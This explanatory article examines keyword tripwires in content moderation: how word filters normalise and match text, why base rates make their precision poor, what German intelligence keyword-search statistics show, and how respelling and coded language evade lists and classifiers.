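# Keyword tripwires: why they fail as safety mechanisms, and what replaced them

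## What a keyword tripwire is and how to score one

A keyword tripwire is a rule that acts on a message because it contains a listed word, phrase or pattern. The rule can block the message, flag it for a person to read, or report the sender. Moderators tend to call it a "word filter" or "blocklist", and compliance officers call it a "lexicon". Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* lists keyword blocklists among the simple approaches to automated moderation. "Tripwire" has an unrelated meaning in AI policy, where it refers to a capability threshold, an ability in an AI model that would call for strong safeguards, as in Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024).

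Organizations use word lists to screen text when there is too much for people to read. Germany's foreign intelligence service has searched email traffic for listed terms, and early spam filters ran on similar hand-written rules. US brokerages use lists to monitor their own staff. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007), guidance from the industry's regulator, describes "lexicon-based" review of email as a search for sensitive words or phrases that may signal a problem. Reddit's volunteer moderators use a rule-based tool called AutoModerator, which saves them time but makes mistakes they have to fix, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019). Keyword lists are also still used with large language models. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national safety standard for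 generative AI services in force since 1 November 2025, requires providers to check what users type with keywords, classification models and other means. Its reference methods call for a keyword library of at least 10,000 terms, updated at least once a week.

Keyword tripwires are appealing because looking up words in a list costs almost nothing and takes no noticeable time. If a user complains, the moderator can point to the word that triggered the filter. Changing the list takes minutes. Discourse's guide to Watched Words, for administrators of that forum software, describes lists of up to 2,000 words per action type, bulk upload from a file, and a button for testing a phrase against the list. The work of maintaining the list is easier to overlook. In the interviews for *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of ableist hate on social media, one participant called this work laborious because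 she was constantly adding new variations to her filters.

### From text to alarm

The software first standardises the text, a step called normalisation, so that trivial differences do not prevent a match. At a minimum, it ignores capital letters and punctuation. Stream, which sells chat and moderation software, documents further settings. One reads numbers and symbols as letters, so that "d0g" matches "dog", and another handles plurals. A third, which is off by default, treats look-alike letters as the plain letters they resemble.

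The next step is matching, where small choices have large effects. A whole-word rule for "house" ignores "lighthouse", while a substring rule, which looks for the letters anywhere, matches it. Substring rules have long caused false matches. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because of four letters inside the town's name. A user in Discourse's support thread gives a milder example, in which a substring rule against "ass" would match "passkey". Whole-word rules can miss words because they need spaces or punctuation to find where a word ends. Another user in the same thread found that the filter missed a watched word typed directly between Chinese characters. Discord's developer documentation, *Auto Moderation*, describes both kinds of match, along with prefixes, suffixes, an allow list of exceptions, and regular expressions,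 a notation for patterns such as any eight digits in a row.

A rule can also require several terms together. OpenGuard's *Keyword Filter*, which screens requests to AI models, fires on any listed keyword by default, but its owner can set it to fire only when all of them appear. A rule that requires "refund", "urgent" and "gift card" together will raise fewer false alarms than one that fires on any of them, but it will miss every scam that leaves one out.

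The last part of a tripwire is the action it triggers. Discourse can refuse the post, blank out the word, hold the post until a moderator approves it, publish it with a flag, or silence a new user whose first post contains the word. OpenGuard can take the milder step of only logging the match. The choice of action heavily affects how many false alarms an owner can tolerate, because a wrong flag wastes a minute of a moderator's time, while wrongly silencing a new user may drive them away.

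### Counting right and wrong alarms

A screen can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless message that the screen flags, and a false negative is a harmful message that it misses. The base rate is the share of all messages that are harmful before any screening. Google's machine-learning guidance for developers gives the standard formulas for the rest, which in words are:

- recall = harmful messages flagged ÷ all harmful messages
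- false-positive rate = harmless messages flagged ÷ all harmless messages
- precision = harmful messages flagged ÷ all messages flagged

Precision is the share of items in a moderator's queue that are harmful. Of the three measures, only precision falls when harm becomes rarer and the screen stays the same.

Suppose a platform carries 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. A word list flags 60 of the harmful messages (60% recall) and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones (a 1% false-positive rate). Even at that low false-positive rate, it flags 9,999 harmless messages, about 167 for every harmful one it catches. Only 60 of the 10,059 messages in the moderator's queue are harmful, a precision of about 0.6%, and the other 40 harmful messages never reach the queue.

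Accuracy, the share of all messages that the screen sorts correctly, hides this. The list scores 99.0%, but an empty list, which flags nothing, would score 99.99%. Google advises developers to avoid accuracy for lopsided data like this.

The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Write *p* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false-positive rate:

precision = *pR* ÷ (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

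*pR* is the share of all messages that are true alarms, and (1 − *p*)*F* is the share that are false alarms.

| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 9,999 | 0.6% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Base rate rises tenfold (1,000 harmful) | 600 | 9,990 | 5.7% |
| False-positive rate falls tenfold (to 0.1%) | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
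| Both tenfold changes | 600 | 999 | 37.5% |

Perfect recall barely improves precision. The two tenfold changes improve it by almost the same amount because, when harm is rare and most alarms are false, precision is roughly *pR* ÷ *F*. The builder has some control over both the base rate and the false-positive rate. Screening a riskier stream, such as messages from new accounts, raises the first, and a more careful list lowers the second. Still, for half the flags in the original example to be right, the list could flag only 60 harmless messages in the million, a false-positive rate of 0.006%.

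Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computers for break-ins. Axelsson imagined an installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. Axelsson also warned that making a pattern more general, so that it catches more variations, raises the risk of false alarms.

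Requiring more matches before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but by less than intuition suggests. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system with 1,000 indicators, each of which matches an innocent person 0.5% of the time. The chance of matching 15 indicators named in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. The chance of matching *any* 15 of the 1,000 is about 1 in 4,400, since an innocent person matches five on average, so in a city of a million innocent people the rule flags about 226. That is far fewer than 9,999, and if recall stayed at 60%, about one flag in five would be right. But recall would be unlikely to stay at 60% if a message had to contain 15 listed terms. Pollanen's basic model also treats the matches as independent, whereas words on one subject tend to appear together, so someone who names one drug will often name three.

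The list in the example is still useful as a first sort before human review. A team that reads all 10,059 messages in the queue finds 60 harmful ones, whereas it would expect to find about one in the same number of random messages. But blocking all 10,059 messages because they matched the list is very hard to defend.

Published figures suggest that the example's base rate of 1 in 10,000 is low for some kinds of content and about right for others. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. OpenAI's figures from October 2025, reported by Gizmodo, put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, the same rate as in the example. They put explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent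 at 0.05%, or about nine million of 18 billion messages a week. If the example's list kept its recall and false-positive rate on that traffic, it would raise 5.4 million true alarms a week for suicidal intent and about 180 million false ones.

Much higher precision is possible at base rates like these. Meta reported enforcement precision of around 91% on Facebook for the first half of 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines this measure as correct removals out of all removals. The figure covers removals by every method, so it doesn't show how precise a word list would be on its own. It also doesn't count what the company missed.

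Recall is harder to measure than precision. To estimate precision, a team reads a sample of the flagged messages and counts how many are harmful. To estimate recall, it also has to look for harmful messages among the unflagged ones. In the example, there are 40 among 989,941, or about one in 25,000. FINRA tells firms that doubt their lexicon to consider adding a random review of email. That is sensible, but at this rate a random sample would likely have to be very large to include any harmful messages.

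Evaluators usually use a purpose-built test set in which about half the messages are harmful, which makes precision look much higher than it would be where harmful messages are rare. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned evaluation of a commercial text-safety service called Tuteliq Detect, shows the difference. On English messages about social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money, codes or access), the service had a recall of 92.5%, a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a precision of 95.7%. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 18%, and Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound is 8.3%. In three of the six categories, the service flagged no harmless English messages, but each category had only a hundred or so of them, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, four in five flags could be wrong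 if 1% of messages were harmful.

### Three failures to test for, and the alternative

The rates in the worked example are invented. A real list's rates depend a lot on how well it handles respelling, coded language and context.

The crudest way to evade a keyword list is to respell a word. Discord gives "fr3e D!sc0rd Nitr0" as an example of a sneaky spam post. A list that contains only the ordinary spelling misses it unless normalisation first restores the letters. Normalisation doesn't help when users who expect a filter replace the word altogether, such as by writing "unalive" for "kill", a habit called algospeak. FINRA conceded as early as 2007 that an employee determined to get round a lexicon may succeed by avoiding the words likely to trigger it.

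Because a keyword tripwire is blind to context, it flags harmless text that contains a listed word. FINRA's example is a disclaimer at the foot of a brokerage's emails, "firm does not guarantee", which sets off a rule against "guarantee" in every email that carries it. Respelling and coded language lower recall, while blindness to context raises the false-positive rate. Adding words and loosening patterns to improve recall will usually produce more false positives.

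The main alternative is a contextual classifier, a trained model that scores a whole message or conversation, so the same word can count differently in different settings. Its developers collect examples, label them harmful or harmless, and adjust the model until its scores separate the two groups. They then pick a threshold, and the system flags every message that scores above it. Raising the threshold generally produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and adjusting it gives finer control than adding words to a keyword list or deleting them. Precision is calculated the same way for a classifier as for a keyword list.

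Tuteliq Detect is a classifier of this kind. It takes a conversation and a type of harm, and returns a risk score, the tactics it detected and a recommended action. Tuzhykov's test included 149 pairs of messages, one harmful and one harmless. The harmless message kept most of the harmful one's words but dropped the harmful part, such as pressure to send money or a demand for secrecy. Tuteliq Detect classified both messages correctly in 139 pairs. But it missed 39 of 107 messages in which a bystander reported harm done to someone else, though Tuzhykov sent these without the settings the service offers for reports.

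## Counting the alarms: keyword searches in email surveillance

Someone has to deal with every alarm a screen raises, so its owner needs to estimate how many there will be before switching it on. Germany publishes alarm counts for its foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), which searches emails, faxes and phone calls for listed terms. In 2010 those terms matched more than 37 million communications, and 213 of them turned out to be relevant.

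The BND runs these searches under the G10 Act, named after the article of the German constitution that protects the privacy of letters and telecommunications. The service monitors international traffic on up to 20% of a cable or satellite link's capacity and uses software to pick out whatever matches a search term, without starting from a suspect. Each search must serve a purpose listed in the act, such as detecting terrorism, arms proliferation or people smuggling. According to Schaller's study of German intelligence law, *Strategic Surveillance and Extraterritorial Basic Rights Protection*, the interior ministry orders the search for renewable periods of up to three months. An independent body, the G10 Commission, then decides whether the order and its search terms are admissible and necessary, so the 2010 list had passed an outside review.

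### The flood of 2010

The Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, a panel of members of parliament that oversees the intelligence services, publishes the figures each year. Its *Bericht gemäß § 14 Absatz 1 Satz 2 des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung* (2012) covers 2010. In the table, a hit is a communication that matched at least one search term.

| Field, 2010 | Search terms (first half / second half) | Hits | Relevant | Hits per relevant item |
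|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 1,944 / 1,808 | 10,213,329 | 29 | 352,184 |
| Arms proliferation | 12,843 / 13,304 | 27,079,533 | 180 | 150,442 |
| People smuggling | 313 / 321 | 45,655 | 4 | 11,414 |
| All three | | 37,338,517 | 213 | 175,298 |

The report lists only 12 of the 213 relevant items as emails, all in the arms field. The rest were 94 faxes, 83 voice calls, 17 captures from web forums and 7 captures of metadata (data about a communication, such as who contacted whom and when).

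Email produced nearly all the false alarms. In the terrorism field it accounted for 10,208,525 hits, and none of the 29 relevant items is listed as an email. Other channels produced 4,804 hits. If all 29 relevant items were among those, about one in 166 was useful, compared with one in 352,184 across all channels. The panel doesn't say under which channel it counted the web-forum captures, so the true proportion could be lower. The pattern is clearer in the smuggling field, where email produced 45,599 hits and other channels produced 56. All four relevant items were voice calls.

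A builder who looked only at the combined total would have missed this. The same keyword list can be useless on one channel and tolerable on another, so alarms are worth counting separately for each.

### From one in 352,184 to one in 13

The terrorism field changed greatly over the next two years. The 2008 and 2009 figures below come from a Bundestag paper of December 2010, and those for 2011 and 2012 from the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht gemäß § 14 Absatz 1 Satz 2 des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung* (2013).

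| Year | Hits | Relevant | Precision | Hits per relevant item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 349,855 | 9 | 0.003% | 38,873 |
| 2009 | 1,807,580 | 69 | 0.004% | 26,197 |
| 2010 | 10,213,329 | 29 | 0.0003% | 352,184 |
| 2011 | 329,628 | 136 | 0.04% | 2,424 |
| 2012 | 1,804 | 137 | 7.6% | 13 |

The invented list in the worked example had a precision of 0.6%. Actual precision was about 2,100 times lower than that in 2010, but more than ten times higher than that by 2012. Most of the improvement came from removing false alarms. Between 2010 and 2012, hits fell by a factor of about 5,700, while relevant items rose less than fivefold.

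Across all fields, hits rose from about 2.2 million in 2008 to 37.3 million in 2010, while the number of relevant items fell from 394 to 213.

The Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium blamed spam for the large number of hits, because some search terms are common or topical words that also appear in a lot of spam. The panel cited general estimates that about 90% of international email was spam. That share alone can't explain the 2010 figures, since removing 90% of the terrorism hits would still leave about a million, or some 35,000 for every relevant item. Either spam made up much more than 90% of the hits, or the list also matched a lot of ordinary mail.

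In its report on 2012, the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium attributed the 2010 surge in hits to a worldwide spam wave, and the later fall to the BND's improvements to its automatic selection procedure. The panel didn't describe the improvements or say whether they involved machine learning. It also didn't separate the effect of better selection from the effect of the spam wave passing, and hits had already begun to decline during 2010.

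Email accounted for 99.7% of the drop in terrorism hits in 2012, with email hits falling from 327,557 in 2011 to 595. Hits from all other channels fell only from 2,071 to 1,209. Either the BND or the end of the spam wave removed more than 300,000 emails from the results, but the number of items the service considered relevant stayed almost the same, at 136 and then 137.

### Searching for words and searching for addresses

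The 2012 report also divides the search terms into formal terms and content terms, which the panel's report covering 2022 defines (Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung*, 2024). Formal terms are identifiers such as telephone and fax numbers, email addresses, IP addresses (which identify an internet connection) and IMEI numbers (which identify a mobile phone). Content terms are words to look for in the message itself, such as the names of particular military goods.

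A content term is a keyword tripwire in this report's sense. A formal term instead selects a message by its sender, its recipient or the device used, regardless of what the message says. Spam filters use similar evidence when they consider a sender's reputation.

In 2012 most terms on the terrorism list were formal terms. In the first half of the year, 76 of its 1,164 terms concerned content, and in the second half, 88 of 1,065 did. The arms field used far more content terms and had far worse results.

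| Field, 2012 | Formal terms | Content terms | Hits | Relevant | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People smuggling | 150–282 | none | 390 | 44 | 11.3% |
| Terrorism | 977–1,088 | 76–88 | 1,804 | 137 | 7.6% |
| Arms proliferation | 10,320–11,591 | 1,432 | 849,497 | 107 | 0.013% |

The field with no content terms had the highest precision, and the arms field, which had the most, had by far the lowest. Content terms may not be the only reason, because the three fields cover different subjects and the arms field also had about ten times as many formal terms as the terrorism field. The arms field's 1,432 content terms were 16 to 19 times as many as the terrorism field's, but it had 471 times as many hits.

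A likely explanation is that some arms words were much more common than others. The name of a military product can appear in news stories, catalogues and routine trade correspondence, and one such word can produce more hits than hundreds of rare ones. The panel doesn't publish hits per term, so outsiders can't check this.

The reports also don't show whether the BND cleaned up the terrorism field by replacing words with addresses, because the 2010 report gives only the total number of terms and doesn't split them by type. The list shrank from 1,944 terms at the start of 2010 to 1,065 at the end of 2012, but the content terms may have been few all along. In the arms field, the number of terms barely changed between early 2010 and early 2012, yet hits fell by a factor of 32 from 2010 to 2012. The size of the list can't explain that drop, which points to the selection software or the spam.

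Formal terms require somebody to know the address first. A search for a known smuggler's phone number will also find people who call that number, but it won't find a group that has no contact with anyone on the list. Content terms might find such a group, which may be why the arms field kept so many of them. German law also bars the BND from using formal terms that single out particular lines, except for lines abroad where it can rule out deliberately targeting German nationals.

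The BND's searches in cases of danger to a person abroad, mostly kidnappings, suggest that starting from a specific incident can make a search much more productive but doesn't guarantee results. In 2009, four such searches, all related to pirate attacks, led to 436 relevant reports containing personal data, according to the Bundestag paper. That is more than the 278 relevant items from the general terrorism and arms searches that year, although the two counts may not measure the same thing. In 2010, however, five danger-to-person searches produced only three relevant items.

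### What the counts leave out

The reports contain enough data to calculate precision but not recall. Nobody outside the BND can say how many relevant messages matched no search term, and the panel doesn't mention any sampling of unmatched traffic. The 137 relevant items from 2012 could be nearly all the relevant messages or a small part of them.

The false-positive rate is unknown too, because the panel doesn't publish how many messages the software searched. Ten million false alarms would mean a false-positive rate of 1% if the BND had searched a billion harmless messages and 0.1% if it had searched ten billion, though precision would be the same in both cases.

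The BND also decides for itself which hits are "relevant". It counts a hit if it considers the message useful for intelligence purposes, which is a looser test than finding a terrorist or an arms dealer. Stricter or more generous analysts would have produced a different precision from the same messages. No plausible difference in standards could explain the 26,700-fold rise in precision between 2010 and 2012, but one could easily account for the gap between the smuggling field's 11.3% and the terrorism field's 7.6%.

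The G10 figures don't include the BND's monitoring of foreigners abroad, which falls under separate and much looser rules. As Schaller explains, the service applies the G10 Act to international communications that involve a German national or someone in Germany.

### The latest figures and the new law

The panel's report on 2022, published in December 2024, shows a much smaller operation. The BND used 1,440 search terms in the first half of the year and 1,286 in the second, across terrorism, arms proliferation and smuggling. In early 2010 it used 15,100 for the same three fields. The terms produced 543 hits in 2022, 351 in the first half and 192 in the second, compared with 37 million in 2010.

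The BND used these searches to write 22 reports, which the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium calls "G 10-Meldungen". That is one report for every 25 hits, but this 4% isn't precision in the earlier sense, because a single report could draw on several communications and the BND could have found a communication relevant without writing a report about it. The panel no longer gives separate figures for formal and content terms, so the decline doesn't show which type the BND cut.

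In October 2024 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the G10 Act's power to search for cyber threats incompatible with the constitution, but allowed it to continue, with conditions, until the end of 2026 at the latest. The BND had already stopped these searches in March 2019. On 13 November 2026 parliament passed a broad reform of intelligence law (Hausding, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, 2026). The vote was 308 to 190, with 71 abstentions (Bundestag, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, 2026). The reform is meant to meet the court's requirements and to strengthen the BND and the domestic intelligence service.

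The intelligence reform may also change who reviews the search terms. Under the bill the cabinet approved in August, a single control council would take over the work of the G10 Commission and approve intrusive measures in advance, according to Grosswald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures*. Parliament amended the bill before passing it.

### Estimating the load in advance

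The number of alarms is the number of messages times the denominator of the precision formula. When harm is rare, that is close to the number of messages times the false-positive rate. This makes the number of alarms much easier to estimate than recall, because the builder only needs to know how often the list matches ordinary traffic, not how many harmful messages exist.

The simplest way to estimate how many alarms a keyword list will raise is to run it over a random sample of past messages, with every action switched off, and count the hits. If 100 of 10,000 messages match, the hit rate is about 1%, and a platform with a million messages a day should expect about 10,000 daily alarms. The random error on a count of *k* hits is roughly √*k*, so 100 hits give a 95% range of about 80 to 120, or 8,000 to 12,000 alarms a day. A sample that produces only four hits is too small to plan with.

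This range assumes that messages are independent, but spam messages are not. A single campaign can send the same text millions of times, so a sample taken from one hour may contain none of it or consist almost entirely of it. Spreading the sample over several weeks reduces this problem.

Even a good sample can badly underestimate future hits. An estimate based on the BND's 2008 terrorism figures would have been about 350,000 hits a year, but two years later there were 29 times as many. A keyword list that produces a manageable number of alarms in an ordinary month therefore needs a plan for a surge, such as a limit on how many alarms a single term can raise before someone checks the term.

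Counting hits per term during the dry run also helps. If 200 brokerage employees each send 30 emails a day with FINRA's "firm does not guarantee" disclaimer at the bottom, the rule against "guarantee" raises 6,000 alarms a day from the disclaimers alone. Removing the disclaimer before matching prevents these alarms, and the rule can still catch an employee who uses the word in the message itself.

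Next, someone should read a random sample of the hits. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* checks that find nothing, the true rate is unlikely to exceed 3 ÷ *n*, so if none of 300 hits is harmful, precision is probably below 1%. That is enough to rule out automatic blocking, so a team doesn't need to read the roughly one million hits it would take to show that a list was as imprecise as the BND's terrorism list in 2010.

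A team can also start from its available staff and calculate how many messages the list can flag. Suppose two reviewers have 270 hours a month between them and each alarm takes a minute to review. They can handle 16,200 alarms a month. If the platform carries ten million messages a month, the list can flag no more than 0.16% of them. With the worked example's base rate of 1 in 10,000 and recall of 60%, 600 of those 16,200 alarms would be real, a precision of 3.7%. If the dry run flags 1% of messages, the team needs a narrower list, about six times as many reviewers, or a policy of reading only a sample.

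### The cost of a false alarm

Reading time is the easiest burden to calculate. The table below assumes that a person glances at each of the BND's hits for ten seconds and works 1,600 hours a year. The panel doesn't say how many hits a person opened, and software may well have discarded most of the spam after the keywords matched.

| Year | Hits, all three fields | Hours of reading | Full-time readers | Hours per relevant item |
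|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 37,338,517 | 103,718 | 65 | 487 |
| 2011 | 2,875,000 | 7,986 | 5 | 28 |
| 2012 | 851,691 | 2,366 | 1.5 | 8 |

At the same speed, the 543 hits of 2022 would take about an hour and a half. At ten minutes per hit, analysts could read each one properly in a total of about 90 hours. Spending ten minutes per hit in 2010 would have required nearly 3,900 people.

Ten seconds is also very little time to recognise a disguised arms deal. An overloaded team has to read faster or skip alarms, and either way it will miss some of the relevant messages that the list flagged. These misses don't count against the list's recall, but the result is the same as if the list hadn't flagged the messages. The BND found fewer relevant items in 2010 than in any other year from 2008 to 2012. Overloaded analysts are one possible reason, though there may simply have been fewer relevant messages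 that year.

A false alarm also harms the person whose message triggers it. The Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium calls it a serious intrusion on a basic right when the state reads letters or monitors telecommunications, and says secrecy makes the intrusion worse because the person can't take part in the procedure. This hardly matters for spam, but if only one in a thousand of the 2010 hits was a genuine private message, the searches collected more than 37,000 of them.

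Very few of these people would ever find out. The law requires the BND to notify those affected once a search is over, unless it deletes their data immediately. The BND can also delay notification if telling them would endanger the purpose of the search. In 2010 the G10 Commission considered eight notification cases related to terrorism and agreed in each that the BND did not have to notify those affected for the time being. In 2012 it considered 30 such cases, and the BND decided to notify those affected in 11 of them.

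This secrecy also removes a way of improving the list, because people can't complain about false alarms they never learn of. In 2010, the G10 Commission received nine complaints from people who suspected that one of the intelligence services had intercepted their communications, and found no violation in any of them. Nine complaints could not have shown which search terms were producing 37 million hits. Whoever runs such a secret search therefore has to find the bad terms by counting the alarms each one sets off.

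## Testing a word list against respelling and coded language

A count of alarms leaves out the harmful messages that a word list misses. People who know about the list can make it miss more by respelling a listed word or replacing it with a code word. These two evasions need separate tests because their remedies differ. A program can often undo a respelling by rule, but some TikTok users write "accountant" to mean "sex worker", and no rule about letters connects the two.

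### Why listing the variants fails

People swap letters for digits, symbols or look-alikes from another alphabet, and put spaces or punctuation between letters. They also misspell words on purpose, usually by doubling, dropping or transposing a letter. Google (2023) reports that abusers also insert invisible characters and pad messages with extra keywords to get past its filters.

A moderator who notices a new spelling will usually add it to the list, which works until another appears. Suppose a listed word has seven letters and each can be written four ways, either plain or as one of three substitutes. The word then has 4⁷, or 16,384, spellings. If the writer can also put a dot in any of the six gaps between letters, each spelling has 2⁶, or 64, versions, for a total of more than a million. Discourse allows 2,000 words per action, so the undotted spellings alone would fill eight lists. They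 would also outnumber the 10,000 terms that China's national standard specifies for a provider's entire keyword library.

Converting substituted characters back to letters before matching takes far less work than listing every spelling. For a seven-letter word with three substitutes per letter, a table of at most 21 entries converts all 16,384 spellings to the plain word. The same entries work for every other word on the list that uses those letters.

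### Undoing a respelling

Converting symbols to letters also changes harmless text. If 4 stands for "a" and 5 for "s", then "455" becomes "ass", and a hotel's filter will flag messages about room 455. Some symbols are also ambiguous. The digit 1 can replace "i" or "l", so the program has to try both, which gives a harmless string two chances to match.

Look-alike letters need a different kind of table. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to almost every character people write with, has many characters that look the same on a screen. Its normalisation form NFKC turns full-width letters, circled letters and the bold and italic alphabets meant for mathematics into plain letters. It doesn't change the Cyrillic "а", which is a separate letter that looks like the Latin "a", or remove zero-width spaces, which take up no room on the screen. The builder has to delete those spaces in a separate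 step and use another table for the look-alikes, such as the Unicode Consortium's list of confusable characters.

These conversions can damage text in other languages. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, turns into "cop" when a program replaces its Cyrillic letters with Latin ones. Converting only words that mix two alphabets avoids this, since ordinary Russian and English words rarely do. Removing accents is riskier because it turns the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), so a filter for Spanish text could flag one of the most common words in the language.

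To catch a word with spaces between its letters, a filter can delete every space and search for the word anywhere in the remaining text. This brings back the Scunthorpe problem, the usual name for false matches inside innocent words, after the town whose residents AOL's filter turned away. "Was sent" becomes "wassent", which contains "ass", so false matches can now occur across the gap between any two words as well as inside a single word. A safer rule joins only runs of single letters, which turns "d o g" into "dog" without changing "was sent". An allow list like Discord's can exempt "Scunthorpe", but its owner has to think of each innocent word in advance or wait for a complaint.

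Deliberate misspellings follow no fixed table, so filters can instead compare words by edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into another. "Idiiot" is one edit from "idiot". The method works badly on short words. A rule against "kill" that tolerates one edit also matches "bill", "hill", "skill" and "will". If "will" appeared in 5% of a million messages, this rule would raise 50,000 false alarms, five times as many as the entire list in the worked example. Long words have far fewer near matches, and hardly any English word is one letter away from "cocaine", so it makes sense to require exact matches for short words and allow an edit or two only for long ones. Exempting all dictionary words removes most of the remaining false matches, but it also exempts misspellings that happen to be real words, such as "corn" for "porn".

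A builder can judge each of these steps by the alarms it adds. In the worked example, 100 of a million messages are harmful and the list misses 40 of them. Suppose 10 of those 40 contain respelled words, and a looser rule catches all 10 but also matches one harmless message in a thousand. The rule would add about 1,000 false alarms and 10 true ones, so about 1% of the new alarms would be real, slightly better than the list's existing precision of 0.6%. The rule might be worth having if people review the flags.

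### Teaching a model to read altered words

Respelling can also defeat a trained classifier. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (February 2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested Perspective, a new tool from Google and Jigsaw that scored how toxic a comment was. They took nine insulting phrases that scored 79% to 91% on the tool's demonstration page and altered the offensive words by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or inserting a dot or spaces. The scores fell to between 2% and 20%. One phrase that called an opinion stupid dropped from 89% to 17% when they swapped two letters.

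Hosseini's team found these alterations by trial and error, so the nine phrases show that evasion was possible but not how often it would succeed. Perspective handled random misspellings somewhat better. But an alteration that worked in one phrase was likely to work on the same word in another, so an abuser could build a dictionary of reliable spellings. The team considered adding altered words to the training data, correcting spelling before the check, and temporarily blocking users who repeatedly fail it. They doubted that training could cover every variant of every word and warned that spell-checking might increase false alarms.

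Google later changed how its classifiers process words. Many language models split text into familiar chunks, and an unfamiliar spelling splits into different chunks from the original. In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe an encoder that uses a small neural network to turn a word's individual characters, up to 16 of them, into a list of 256 numbers. They trained the network on copies of words from 157 languages, most with random typos added, so that different versions of the same word would produce similar numbers. A classifier that uses RETVec can therefore treat a misspelling much like the original even if nobody has listed it.

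The team then attacked classifiers that sort news stories by topic, using three programs that search for damaging misspellings. The attacks succeeded 71% of the time against a classifier that used SentencePiece, a common way of breaking text into chunks, and 45% of the time against one that used RETVec. The RETVec classifier's accuracy still fell from 93.7% to 51.7% under attack. Nearly all of the improvement over SentencePiece came from reading characters, since the encoder without its typo-trained network already lowered the success rate to 46%.

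According to Google, RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, reduced its false-positive rate by 19.4% and cut the model's use of specialised processors by 83%. In their own test on Google's email data, at a false-positive rate of 0.80%, Bursztein and colleagues found that RETVec caught 38% of the spam that the older model would have missed, but this raised recall by only about 0.51 percentage points. Together, those two figures imply that recall rose from about 98.7% to 99.2%. Half a percentage point is a lot of spam for Gmail, but the result gives a builder whose word list has 60% recall no reason to expect a jump to 98%.

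In 2022, Jigsaw also moved Perspective to a model that processes text character by character, a change that doesn't help when the problem is what a sentence means. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) tested the updated tool on a new benchmark focused on meaning and still found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxic language.

Large language models now cope well with most respelling. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) took 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered up to five words in each, using seven methods, to produce 700 versions. They asked seven models whether each version contained misinformation. When words were respelled with digits and symbols, six of the seven models recognised most of the statements even at the highest level of alteration. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, caught more than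 80%. The main obstacle to using such models is probably the cost of running one on every message.

### When the substitute is an ordinary word

Conversion tables don't help with coded language, because there is no odd spelling to repair. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of "pot", which can mean marijuana or a container, and "heater", which can mean a gun or a household appliance. A list that includes "pot" will flag recipes. "Corn" for "porn" is a borderline case because it changes only one letter, but a filter that reverses the change will also flag farmers' posts about corn.

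To curb posts that promote eating disorders, Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags and put warnings on others. Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to misspelled versions of the moderated tags, and that the misspellings became more elaborate over time. One of them, *#thyghgapp*, gave the study its title. Communities that used the variants showed 15–30% more participation and support. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports that these communities' posts also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than those of the larger community of people with eating disorders.

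This comparison can't establish the further claim in Georgia Tech's headline, that banning words makes the problem worse. The most committed users may have been the ones who learned the new tags, in which case they would have posted more, and more disturbing, content anyway. The study does show that the blocked tags were a poor guide to how much of this content remained. The team suggested leaving the tags searchable and putting links to organisations that offer help on the results page.

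*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes later users who, instead of misspelling terms, avoided hashtags and other textual clues altogether, so a word list had nothing to match. Similar content has survived on TikTok under #edsheeran, according to *Visions of recovery*, a study of people recovering from eating disorders. The singer's name begins with the initials of "eating disorder", and blocking the hashtag would mostly affect people looking for music.

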